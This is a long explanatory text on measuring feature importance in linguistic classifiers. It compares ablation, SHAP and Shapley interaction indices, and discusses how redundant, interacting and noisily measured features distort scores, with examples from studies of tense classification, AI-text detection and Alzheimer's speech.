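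Kumar and colleagues don't recommend conditional filling either. It requires modeling how every subset of features relates to the rest, and *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets. Adding an exact copy of a feature can also change the Shapley values, even if the predictions stay the same. The researchers conclude that Shapley values are not a general solution for measuring feature importance.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues support each kind of filling with an experiment. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model the independent value is the change in output from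 setting a feature to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what the values mean but adds little reason to prefer them.

The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The researchers first used a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Conditional filling spread the credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. However, independent filling did about as well once they switched to a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Training that model took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

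Independent filling is still the better choice for checking what a particular classifier relies on, but a linguist should check how many of the artificial nouns could exist. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the wider debate remains open, so anyone who publishes a SHAP ranking should at least state which kind of filling produced it.

### Computing the values

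Three features have eight subsets, but 101 features have more than 10³⁰. Nobody can run a classifier that many times, so the software either uses the structure of a particular kind of model or works with a sample of subsets.

| Estimator | Models | Filling | Cost for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SHAP | Linear | Independent | Proportional to the number of features |
| Interventional Tree SHAP | Decision trees | Independent | Proportional to tree size and number of background examples |
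| Path-dependent Tree SHAP | Decision trees | Roughly conditional | Depends on tree size, with no separate background data |
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Usually independent | Number of sampled subsets times number of background examples |

For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value in this example and its background average. If "ends in *-a*" has a weight of 2 and half the background nouns end in *-a*, the ending of *mirena* gets 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. In logistic regression, Shapley values computed this way add up on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "feminine" to the probability of "masculine"), not on the scale of probability.

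Tree SHAP works on decision trees, including large ensembles. The interventional version calculates the independent values exactly. The path-dependent version follows both branches wherever a tree splits on an absent feature, and weights them by how many training examples went each way. This only approximates conditional filling. Kumar and colleagues point out that the path-dependent version cannot give credit to a variable the model doesn't use, because the trees contain no information about it.

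Kernel SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs. It samples subsets of the features, fills in the rest, and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which features are present. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. A subset of *k* features gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of subsets of that size. Subsets with very few features or nearly all of them therefore count most. With 2,000 sampled subsets and 100 background nouns, explaining one noun takes about 200,000 predictions.

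The sampling is random, so two runs can rank features with similar Shapley values differently. In their survey of these algorithms, Chen and colleagues compared several sampling methods with exact values. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each subset with its complement converged fastest. With 280 features, methods that concentrate on the features whose contributions vary most did better.

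### From one prediction to a ranking

To rank features for a whole dataset, analysts usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values over the examples. If they averaged the signed values, positive and negative contributions would cancel. For example, if the ending adds 0.25 to the probability of "feminine" for half the nouns and subtracts 0.25 for the other half, its mean SHAP value is zero, but its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25.

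But absolute values don't show the direction of a feature's effect. A classifier that had learned the ending rule backwards could give the ending the same mean absolute SHAP value as one that had learned it correctly. Testing the prediction that *-a* points towards feminine requires the signed values for the last letter, which should be mostly positive for nouns in *-a* and mostly negative for the others. With more than two classes, each feature has a separate signed value for each class.

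Chen and Guo prove that a feature's Shapley value against a fixed baseline cannot be negative if replacing the baseline value with the feature's actual value never lowers the output, whatever the other features are. A clearly negative value would therefore refute the claim that a cue always pushes the classifier towards a class. They apply this to words in financial news, where "strong" raises the sentiment score as expected.

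A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when increasing it would lower the model's output. Kumar and colleagues give the example *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at *x* = 1 is 2, so *x* gets a value of +2. Yet the output peaks at *x* = 1, so increasing *x* lowers it. For numerical features such as sentence length, plotting the SHAP values against the feature's values is safer than relying on the sign of their average.

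A large SHAP value, positive or negative, doesn't show that a feature improves accuracy, because the calculation doesn't use the correct labels. If someone swapped all the gender labels in the test set, a classifier with 90% accuracy would drop to 10% and every SHAP value would stay the same. Applying the Shapley formula to the model's error instead of its output would make the values describe accuracy, but the usual SHAP rankings use the output.

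People can easily miss the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because some highly ranked features matched their intuitions about the business. A linguist who sees verb tense at the top of a feature ranking could make the same mistake.

### Tense tags and the top 40 features

In *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* (2026), Cleveland and Bearman classified 1,799 English sentences by whether they were mainly about the past, present or future. About 80% came from State of the Union addresses. Each sentence had 101 features: counts of 49 part-of-speech tags, 45 grammatical relations and seven patterns that express the future. An ensemble of decision trees got 92% of the 450 test sentences right. These were the ten features with the highest mean absolute SHAP:

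| Rank | Feature counted | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past-tense verbs | 1.66 |
| 2 | Base-form verbs | 0.75 |
| 3 | Modal verbs | 0.50 |
| 4 | Present-tense verbs, except third person singular | 0.38 |
| 5 | Past participles | 0.38 |
| 6 | Punctuation | 0.26 |
| 7 | Adjectives modifying nouns | 0.21 |
| 8 | Third person singular present verbs | 0.20 |
| 9 | One of the future patterns | 0.18 |
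| 10 | Singular proper nouns | 0.16 |

The first five are what a linguist would expect, since English often expresses the future with a modal and a base form, as in *will go*. Punctuation, adjectives and proper nouns are more surprising. Cleveland and Bearman suggest that these features may have hidden relationships with time. That is possible, but template sentences in the dataset could explain some of them more simply. About 19% of the sentences came from templates that the researchers wrote to correct the classifier's errors. One future template begins with *I* and contains *go to Paris*, so every sentence made from it has a personal pronoun and a proper noun. If the three classes got different numbers of template sentences, or templates with different words, the classifier could have learned to recognise the templates. Recomputing the SHAP values on the speeches alone would help to distinguish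 between these explanations.

The ranking by absolute value also doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against a class. The study reports that past-tense verbs make a major contribution to the "present" class. Presumably they count against it, but only signed values can confirm that.

Cleveland and Bearman recognise that SHAP cannot show whether a feature is necessary for accuracy, so they retrained the classifier on only the highest-ranked features, gradually adding more. Accuracy rose up to about 40 features and then levelled off. This is good evidence that 40 features are enough for this classifier on these sentences, but we can learn little from it about any one of the 40.

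When features are added in SHAP order, the tenth step measures how much the tenth feature adds to the nine ranked above it, while leave-one-feature-out ablation measures how much the classifier loses when that feature is removed and the other 100 remain. In the invented language, guessing gives 50% accuracy, the article or the ending alone can give 90%, and both together can give 98%. Whichever cue ranks first therefore appears to add 40 points, and the other appears to add eight. In ablation, removing either cue lowers accuracy by eight points.

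The same caution applies to the flat part of the curve. The other 61 features may contain useful information that the first 40 already supply. Some of the first 40 may also be unnecessary, since a feature can rank highly by influencing predictions without improving them.

### When the leading features change

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, used SHAP to find out why detectors of AI-generated text work on one dataset and fail on another. They selected 30 of 38 linguistic features for each of two datasets. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING is broader and includes peer reviews and scientific papers. The most important feature by SHAP was the diversity of part-of-speech tags on PAN CLEF, while on COLING the most important were the number of paragraphs and how much a compression program could shrink the text.

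An ensemble of decision trees trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 of 96.9% on that dataset but only 67.2% on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the peculiarities of each dataset rather than general signs of machine authorship. The drop supports this for PAN CLEF, but the same kind of classifier trained on COLING scored 78.5% on COLING and 78.6% on PAN CLEF, so what it learned transferred fairly well.

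The change in ranking is weaker evidence than the drop in performance. Mean absolute SHAP depends on how much a feature varies in the data as well as on how the model uses it. The same model could have different top features on two collections if paragraph counts varied widely in one and hardly at all in the other. Computing both classifiers' SHAP values on the same texts, with the same background data, would remove this effect.

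The study also seems to measure tag diversity inconsistently. It defines tag diversity as the entropy of the tags and reports averages of about 2.2 on PAN CLEF and 12.0 on COLING. With the 49 tags in Cleveland and Bearman's inventory, entropy cannot exceed log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits, so the two averages almost certainly come from different calculations. This may explain part of the change in ranking and perhaps part of the drop, since a classifier trained on values near 2 would have been applied to values near 12.

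The study's most convincing use of SHAP is its analysis of individual errors. A classifier trained on COLING wrongly labelled 2,753 of 3,720 human-written test texts as AI-generated. By SHAP value, the number of paragraphs, the classifier's most important feature, was often the strongest influence on these errors. The misclassified human texts had a median of one paragraph, as did the correctly identified AI texts, while the correctly identified human texts had a median of 17. The classifier had apparently learned to treat a single paragraph as a sign of AI.

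## Why redundant and interacting features distort both measures

Ablation and Shapley values both give each feature a single score, but a feature's usefulness often depends on which other features the classifier receives. A feature may duplicate another (redundancy) or help only in combination with another (interaction). In either case, a correctly calculated score can mislead a reader.

Two small cases show how this distortion happens. In both, accuracy is divided between two features, and the two classes are equally common, so guessing gives 50%. The analyst trains a separate classifier on every subset of the two features.

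| | Redundant cues | Interacting cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy with either one | 80 | 50 |
| Accuracy with both | 82 | 90 |
| Ablation drop for each | 2 | 40 |
| Shapley value for each | 16 | 20 |

### Cues that can replace each other

Suppose the redundant features are a sentence's length in words and its length in letters. Removing either one lowers accuracy from 82% to 80%, so each has an ablation score of 2 points. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature comes first adds 30 points and the other adds 2, so each gets the average, 16 points.

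Deleting both features would lower accuracy by 32 points, so the two separate drops of 2 points understate how much sentence length matters. The Shapley values of 16 points don't match the effect of adding or removing either feature. Using one feature alone raises accuracy by 30 points, and deleting one while keeping the other lowers it by only 2.

The small drop is still the right measure for someone who wants to use fewer features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* notes that treating shared information as redundant suits feature selection, but can assign zero importance to a feature that predicts the outcome well.

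*REFRESH* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which forecasts based on SHAP overestimate the effect of removing a feature. When the researchers removed one of several correlated features and retrained, another could take over its role and get a higher SHAP value than before. The removal therefore had minimal effect, smaller than the forecast based on the deleted feature's SHAP value. Forecasts for removing whole groups of correlated features were fairly close to the actual results.

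Adding copies of a feature makes both scores less informative. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider an outcome that depends on one feature with many exact copies. That feature's ablation drop is zero, and its Shapley value approaches zero as the number of copies grows. They also show that a feature with no role in producing the outcome can get a large Shapley value because it duplicates features that do have a role, as with conditional filling.

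Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values take far more computation than ablation and offer little extra benefit. They recommend dividing the drop from ablation by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this gives the square of the feature's coefficient, however correlated the features are. But it requires dividing one tiny estimate by another when features are near-duplicates, and zero by zero when they are exact copies.

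### Cues that only work together

For the interacting case, suppose every review contains either *good* or *bad*, and half the reviews with each word have *not* in front of it. Knowing only that a review contains *good* doesn't help predict its sentiment, because *good* and *not good* are equally common. Knowing only that it contains *not* doesn't help either. With both features, the classifier gets 90% right, and the remaining errors might come from sarcasm.

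The two features add 40 points together and nothing alone. Removing either one lowers the score by 40 points, which could be misread as showing that each adds 40 points by itself or that together they add 80. The Shapley values of 20 correctly sum to 40, but they make each feature look moderately useful on its own. An analyst who tested each feature alone and kept only the useful ones would discard both.

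The Shapley values in the two cases, 16 and 20, are similar even though the cases are opposites. Ablation separates them, but its scores of 2 and 40 differ far more than the pairs' total contributions of 32 and 40 points. Verdinelli and Wasserman question whether importance should add up when features interact. Real reviews are less extreme than this example because most sentiment words aren't negated, so the sentiment word would also help on its own.

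### When the embedding still carries the cue

Redundancy is easy to overlook in a hybrid classifier. Suppose a classifier for the invented language receives both the last letter of each noun and an embedding of the noun. If the embedding reflects spelling, it still contains information about the *-a* of *mirena* after the analyst deletes the last-letter column. The retrained classifier can use that information, and its accuracy may not fall at all.

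This problem could affect the Occitan classifiers. One of the embeddings Chatterjee and colleagues tried, FastText, builds a word's vector from short sequences of its letters, including the ending.

Embeddings can also contain cues unrelated to spelling. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found that BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, encodes negation especially clearly, while some other properties were hard to locate in its vectors. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that linear models could recover part of speech from FastText vectors better than other syntactic features, most of which had little direct relation to the vectors. The analyst therefore has to test whether the embedding in use contains the cue in question, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the cue from the embedding alone. If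 the probe succeeds, deleting the named feature is a poor test of whether the text classifier relies on the cue.

*What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) discusses the argument that an extra linguistic input helps only when a model cannot derive it from the text. Its example is consonant length in Amharic, which the spelling doesn't show. One written verb form can mean "they hear" or "they are heard", depending on the length of a consonant. An embedding of that form alone couldn't replace a feature for consonant length, although the rest of the sentence might supply the same information.

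Named features can also improve a model that already has good embeddings. Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, predicted how German speakers would rate machine-generated summaries and translations. Hybrid models did better than purely neural ones in almost all settings, and linguistic features alone could come close to fine-tuned language models. This resembles the redundant case above, where each source does well alone and the two together do slightly better. Ablating the linguistic features would measure only the gain from adding them to the neural model.

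To remove the cue completely, the analyst has to remove it from the embedding as well. If the cue is a word ending, the analyst can cut it off before computing the embedding, then retrain. For more abstract cues, the analyst can use *concept erasure*. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes a leading method, LEACE, which removes all linearly encoded information about a concept from a vector while changing the rest as little as possible. Researchers then compare the model's predictions before and after erasure.

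Information that is not linearly encoded can survive LEACE. In one comparison in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a probe predicted a binary property with 88.0% accuracy from the original vectors and 84.5% after LEACE, where chance was 50%. Two other methods reduced the probe's accuracy to about 54%, but accuracy on the main task fell by about two points.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports more success with LEACE. After erasing syntactic information, the researchers trained a linear probe to recover it, and in nearly every condition the probe mislabelled at least one word in every test sentence. This result is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that nonlinear traces should be negligible, because a linear probe cannot detect most nonlinear traces, and a probe that mislabelled only one word per sentence would produce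 the same result.

### Lexical diversity beside a stronger feature

Adding an overlapping feature can greatly change another feature's score. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) replicated and extended a system from a 2023 competition whose two tasks were to detect machine-generated English and Spanish text and to attribute it to one of six language models. They added 26 stylistic features in seven groups, including lexical diversity, readability and punctuation.

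They trained one ensemble of decision trees on linguistic features alone. Another ensemble also received the class probabilities from a neural network that measures how predictable each word is to several language models. Skurla and colleagues computed these predictability features in two versions, one with the competition system's language models or close substitutes and one with newer multilingual models. They then removed each group of style features in turn and retrained with three random seeds. These were the average drops in macro-F1 when they removed lexical diversity:

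| Task | Linguistic features only | With original predictability features | With multilingual predictability features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, English | 0.025 | −0.007 | 0.001 |
| Detection, Spanish | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| Attribution, English | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Attribution, Spanish | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| **Average** | **0.038** | **0.016** | **0.012** |

On average, lexical diversity contributed the most of the seven added groups in all three versions, but its contribution shrank by more than half when the classifier also had predictability features. Adding all 26 style features to a classifier that already had the original predictability features raised macro-F1 by only 0.002 to 0.010, which is within the variation between seeds.

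The drop shrinks most for detection, but the classifiers without predictability features were very poor at that task. Their macro-F1 was 0.427 in English and 0.527 in Spanish, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. Losing 0.025 from a score below chance is hardly evidence of a useful cue. Attribution is a better test because the same kind of classifier scored 0.42 to 0.45 there, compared with about 0.17 for guessing among six models. In that task the average drop shrank only from 0.030 to about 0.020, so predictability replaced only part of what lexical diversity contributes.

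Skurla and colleagues also shuffled each group's values in the finished multilingual classifier, without retraining. Macro-F1 fell by 0.299 for the predictability probabilities and by 0.035 for lexical diversity. The drop for lexical diversity is about three times the drop after retraining. Redundancy would produce such a gap because the finished classifier uses lexical diversity, but a retrained one can get much of the same information from other features. Some of the difference may also come from the unnatural combinations of values that shuffling creates. SHAP values also rank predictability far above lexical diversity.

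In experiments by El Attar and colleagues, removing lexical richness lowered the classifier's score by 14.3 points, but the classifier had no features based on a language model's predictions. With such features, the drop might well have been smaller.

### Correlated measures of speech in Alzheimer's disease

When no ablation lowers the score, the features may be redundant. Kurdi (2026), in *Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease*, computed 55 measures of word structure from picture descriptions by 156 English speakers, half of whom had the disease. The measures belong to eight families, such as inflection, tense and word length. Kurdi scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy speaker (0.5 for guessing).

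With the 38 measures that occurred often enough to analyse, the cross-validated AUC was 0.771, and removing any one family of measures changed it by at most 0.033. Yet word length alone reached 0.779 and basic morphology alone reached 0.722, so a small change after removal doesn't mean that a family is uninformative. Kurdi concludes that the families share much of their information. The sample also limits what the ablation could detect, because there were only 108 training speakers and the 95% confidence interval for the full set's AUC ran from 0.677 to 0.865.

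Two of the measures, morphemes per word and the share of words with more than one morpheme, had a correlation of 0.97. Because SHAP divides credit among correlated measures, Kurdi interprets closely related ones together. For a tree ensemble trained on 20 measures, SHAP ranked noun length first under all four methods of choosing the 20, and adverb length next. Measures of suffixes and of progressive verb forms also ranked high. In summary, Kurdi says that shorter words, fewer suffixes and a shift from progressive to past-tense forms push a prediction towards Alzheimer's. This description stays the same however SHAP divides the credit between two near-duplicates.

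Kurdi then compared the SHAP rankings with the attention weights of a neural network that combines BERT with the word-structure measures. The weights determine how much each family contributes to a combined vector. Basic morphology had the largest weight, 0.38, followed by derivation and vocabulary richness at 0.14 to 0.15. Grammatical errors had the smallest, 0.07.

Kurdi treats the agreement between the methods as evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one classifier. Both methods rank errors as least important, but poor measurement could explain that, since a manual check confirmed only 11 of the 109 errors the software detected. The methods agree less about which features are most important. SHAP's top feature belongs to the word-length family, which had a lower attention weight than derivation.

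Attention weights also measure something different from SHAP values. The later layers of a network may make little use of an input with a large weight, and a feature family may get a small weight because BERT's own vector already supplies the same information. This network was also unstable, and its macro-F1 ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 over five random seeds.

### Removing pairs and blocks

To tell redundancy from interaction, the analyst can remove both features at once and compare the result with the two separate drops. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, define a score for each pair:

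pair score(*j*, *k*) = drop(*j*) + drop(*k*) − drop(*j* and *k*)

The pair score is 2 + 2 − 32 = −28 in the redundant case and 40 + 40 − 40 = 40 in the interacting case. A strongly negative score indicates that the features are important but can replace each other, while a strongly positive one indicates an interaction. Every test example has its own pair score, so the analyst can calculate a confidence interval much as for a single drop.

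The number of pairs grows quickly. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and the 284 features in El Attar and colleagues' study would form 40,186. Little and colleagues reduce the computation by training many small models, each on a random sample of the examples and features. To estimate accuracy without *j* and *k*, they average over the models trained without either feature. Once these models are trained, scoring each pair takes almost no extra computation, but the scores describe that collection of models, which may not be the classifier the analyst wanted to check.

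Removing features in pairs is not enough when three features contain the same information. The classifier can still use the third, so the pair score is zero. The analyst has to remove all three, for example by starting with one feature and then removing those most similar to it until the classifier's performance falls. Kurdi's results suggest that even removing a large block of features can leave copies of the information behind.

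A pair score of zero can also hide two effects that cancel. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, give an example with the outcome

*Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *c* *X*₁*X*₂

where both features are normally distributed with a variance of 1. If *c* is 0 and the features are independent, each explains half the variance of *Y* and together they explain all of it. If *c* is √6 and their correlation is 0.5, exactly the same is true. The interaction increases what they explain together, and the correlation reduces it by the same amount. Even with the results for every subset of features, an analyst could not tell the two situations apart.

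König and colleagues separate interaction from dependence by training one more model, which can only add the two features' effects. Whatever the full model explains beyond this additive model comes from interaction, and the rest of the pair's joint effect comes from dependence between the features. They derive the method for squared error in regression, so it doesn't split classification accuracy exactly into these parts.

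*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) splits an ablation score into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, and identifies the other features involved. The split depends on the type of model, so the researchers suggest repeating it with several types.

### Clustering features and scoring groups

Many analysts reduce redundancy among features before training a model. Wong and Tanner clustered their readability features by correlation, separately for each language and using only the training data. El Attar and colleagues relied on theory for three of their feature areas, keeping one measure from each set that captures the same property. They give the type-token ratio and the lemma-token ratio as an example.

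After this step, the remaining feature represents its whole cluster. If the type-token ratio is kept from a cluster of five vocabulary measures, its high SHAP value doesn't show that it matters more than the other four. Clustering by pairwise correlation can also miss a feature that several others determine jointly, such as average word length, which is the number of letters divided by the number of words. It doesn't detect interactions either, because interacting features can be uncorrelated, as *not* and *good* are in the review example.

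Another option is to keep all the features but score them in groups, because the number of features per cue can affect the Shapley values. Suppose the analyst in the redundant case supplies the first cue twice, as two identical columns. Each copy now gets 10.3 points and the second cue gets 11.3. The first cue's total has risen from 16 to 20.7, and the second cue's has fallen by almost five points, although the classifier has no new information. A linguist who builds a dozen features for a favourite cue and only one for another may therefore find that the favourite gets the higher total.

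*groupShapley* (2021) avoids this by treating each group as a single player in the game, which restores the values to 16 and 16. Its simulations show that the sum of the features' separate values often differs from the group's value when the groups depend on each other or the model isn't additive. According to *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021), interactions between two features cancel out of that difference, so the remainder measures interactions among three or more features across groups.

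Grouping features doesn't remove redundancy between the groups. The two cues still get 16 points each, while removing either one causes a drop of only 2 points. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the groups, so it is best to choose them before looking at any scores.

### Shapley interaction indices

Shapley interaction indices give a pair of features a value of its own. They start from the difference between what the pair adds together and what its members add separately. For features *i* and *j*, and a set *S* of other features that are already present, that difference is

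Δᵢⱼ(*S*) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*)

When there are only two features, *S* is empty and the result equals the pair score. The redundant case gives 82 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −28, and the interacting case gives 90 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 40. With more features, an index averages Δᵢⱼ over all the possible sets *S*. Sarpong and Commey describe one such index, the Shapley-Taylor index, which becomes the ordinary Shapley value when it scores only single features. For pairs, its formula is

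*I*(*i*, *j*) = (2/*n*) × Σ Δᵢⱼ(*S*) / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

where *n* is the number of features and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of ways to choose |*S*| features from *n* − 1. In this version, each single feature is credited with what it adds alone. The redundant case becomes 30 + 30 − 28 = 32, and the interacting case becomes 0 + 0 + 40 = 40. These sums describe the two situations much better than 16 + 16 and 20 + 20.

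A negative value can occur without redundancy because a probability cannot exceed 1. If two independent cues each raise the probability of a class to 0.9 on their own, adding the second to the first can raise it by at most another 0.1. The index also depends on what *v* measures. When *v* is the log-odds from a linear classifier and the analyst uses independent filling, every interaction is zero, even between identical features. To detect redundancy in the data, the analyst has to use accuracy or another performance measure as *v* and train a new classifier for each subset, which takes a lot of computation.

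### Interactions and linguistic structure in language models

*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the Shapley-Taylor index to measure how strongly pairs of tokens (words or parts of words) interact in each prediction by a language model. It covers GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and BERT, which predicts hidden words. The score records the size of an interaction but not its sign, so it cannot distinguish tokens that duplicate each other from tokens that work together.

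In both models, tokens interacted less when they were further from each other or from the word being predicted. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared pairs at equal distances to look for an effect of grammar. In GPT-2, every statistically significant correlation showed more interaction between tokens that were closer in the sentence's syntactic structure. In BERT, the correlations went in both directions. Singhvi and colleagues call the GPT-2 correlations strong, but the coefficients range only from −0.05 to −0.09, so syntactic closeness explains very little of the variation.

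The results for idioms fit linguistic theory well. Tokens in the same fixed expression interacted more than average in both models. The effect was larger for idioms such as *close call*, whose meaning doesn't follow from the separate words, than for expressions such as *near miss*, whose words keep their ordinary meanings. The words in both kinds of expression often occur together, so co-occurrence alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

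Singhvi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a speech recognition model, using about 20 minutes of English recordings. Neighbouring stretches of sound interacted more where a consonant met a vowel than where two consonants met. Phoneticians would expect this, because consonants affect how a speaker pronounces the vowels next to them. Consonants that resemble vowels, such as the first sound of *universe*, also tended to interact more with their neighbours.

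The study covers only pairwise interactions, but a phrase such as *not very good* depends on three words at once. Its results are correlations from small, older models. Nobody knows exactly which interactions GPT-2 should have, so a stricter test of the method requires training models on artificial languages with known grammars.

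## When a feature is only a rough stand-in for the cue

Overlap and interaction with other features can distort a feature's score even if the feature matches its cue exactly. Most linguistic features are only proxies for their cues, so an ablation drop or a SHAP value applies to the proxy, not to the cue the linguist had in mind.

### From cue to number

Most proxies come from spelling rules, word lists, automatic taggers or simple counts. Pudasaini and colleagues publish the recipe for each of their 38 features, so a reader can compare each feature's name with what it measures. The hedging score counts words from a prepared list. The count of grammatical mistakes is the number of warnings from a grammar checker. The number of paragraphs is the number of non-empty stretches of text between line breaks, so it changes if pasting the text into another program removes the breaks. The specificity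 score, meant to measure how concrete the language is, is the share of words that are nouns or numerals, so an abstract noun like *idea* raises it as much as a concrete noun like *hammer*.

Le Foll and Shakir describe a more careful tool in *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*. It labels each word's part of speech with a standard tagger, then applies rules that combine spelling patterns with word lists to find constructions such as passives and question tags. The rules have to simplify where a word has several uses. For example, they always count *only* as a downtoner, a word like *almost* that weakens a statement. *So* and *like* each have their own feature because software can't reliably separate their uses.

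When two linguists checked the tags in 60 British and American texts, 97.13% were right. But 12 of the 74 features missed the target of 90% for precision or recall. The weakest included imperatives, *get*-passives, *wh*-questions and clauses with an omitted *that*. The overall figure is high despite these features because words like *the* and *I* are very common and very easy to tag.

### What random errors do to a score

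Suppose two classes of text are equally common and a yes-or-no cue predicts the class correctly 90% of the time. A rule used as a proxy for the cue gives the wrong value for a random 30% of texts. The proxy predicts the right class when the cue points to the right class and the rule measures it correctly (0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63), or when the cue points to the wrong class and the rule measures it incorrectly, so that the two errors cancel (0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03). The proxy is therefore right 66% of the time. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so the measurement errors reduce the advantage over guessing from 40 percentage points to 16.

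The damage can be worse when the classifier has another feature. Suppose this second feature is measured without error, predicts the class correctly 75% of the time, and makes errors that are unrelated to the cue's errors within each class. When two such yes-or-no features disagree, a classifier does best by following the more accurate one.

| | Cue measured exactly | Cue measured by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
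| Accuracy with both features | 90 | 75 |
| Drop without the cue or its proxy | 15 | 0 |
| Drop without the second feature | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley value of the cue or its proxy | 27.5 | 8 |
| Shapley value of the second feature | 12.5 | 17 |

Both rankings reverse, although the language is the same. A linguist who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the cue hardly matters, when the rule just measures it poorly.

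When a feature has several categories, tagging errors also mix the categories' effects. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) derives this for linear regressions in which software guesses people's race, but the algebra also applies to grammatical tags. If the categories are the only inputs, each one's expected coefficient is a weighted average of its own true effect and the true effects of the categories that the software mistakes for it. For example, if a tenth of the verbs tagged as past participles are really simple past, the expected coefficient for participles is 90% of the true participle effect plus 10% of the true simple past effect.

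A noisy feature can also score too high. According to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), importance measures for decision trees tend to favour features with many distinct values, and SHAP can share this bias, ranking such features too high even when they are uninformative. An inaccurate count may therefore outrank a yes-or-no feature that measures its cue well.

### Errors that differ between classes

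If a tool makes more errors in one class than in the other, a useless cue can look useful. Suppose a construction occurs in half the texts by beginners and half the texts by advanced learners. A parser finds every instance in the advanced texts but misses 30% of those in the beginners' texts, so it marks 50% of the advanced texts and 35% of the beginners' texts. A classifier that answers "advanced" whenever the parser marks the construction, and "beginner" otherwise, gets 50% of the advanced texts and 65% of the beginners' texts right. If the two groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 57.5%, and the 7.5-point gain over guessing comes entirely from the parser's mistakes.

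This is likely to happen in learner texts. In *A comparison of automated and manual analyses of syntactic complexity*, Châu and Bulté compared software with hand analysis on 80 English texts by Dutch-speaking beginner and lower-intermediate learners. The learners' errors, parsing errors and search patterns that missed valid constructions made the automatic measures substantially less reliable.

Even classifiers with error rates below 1% have caused substantial bias in later estimates, according to work by Battaglia and colleagues cited in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026). Errors are especially harmful when a construction is rare. If it occurs in one sentence in 100 and the tagger also marks 1% of the other sentences by mistake, about half of the tagger's hits are false.

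### Credit for length, topic or source

Some proxies measure something besides their cue, most often text length. *Using Letter Positional Probabilities to Assess French Word Complexity* (2026) describes classifiers whose features depend on the letters at each position in a word. These features also contain information about length, because only words longer than six letters have anything in the seventh position. With all positions, an ensemble of decision trees classified 83.6% of the words correctly. Word length alone gave 77.3%. With only the first six positions, accuracy was 80.1%, and adding length as a separate feature raised it to 84.0%. Spelling does seem to contribute something beyond length, but even the first six positions probably contain some information about length, because short words leave some of them empty.

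A feature measured over a whole text can also be a rough stand-in. Pudasaini and colleagues count the different sequences of four part-of-speech tags in a text, which is meant to measure syntactic variety, but longer texts tend to have more of them. In the COLING data, human-written texts are on average 9% longer than AI-generated ones and have 9% more of these sequences, so length could account for the whole difference. In the PAN CLEF data, human texts are 21% longer but have 34% more sequences, which length alone is less likely to explain.

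Topic is hard to separate from style. Words such as *family* and *computer* may reflect a speaker's habits or the subject of the conversation. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) found that the ranking of features in a speaker-recognition task depended on how the researchers controlled the topics.

An analyst can check for effects of the data source by training a separate classifier on each source. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, did this for AI-generated text with 14 stylistic features, five kinds of writing and eight language models. They shuffled each feature in the training data, retrained and recorded the loss of accuracy. Lexical diversity was among the top five features in 13 of 14 conditions and entropy in 12. Burstiness, a measure of how unevenly words are distributed,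 ranked third in the pooled data but was much less consistent across the separate conditions. Even a consistent feature may reflect a confound that every source shares. If the AI texts were shorter in every source, for example, any measure that falls with length, such as the type-token ratio, would look consistently important.

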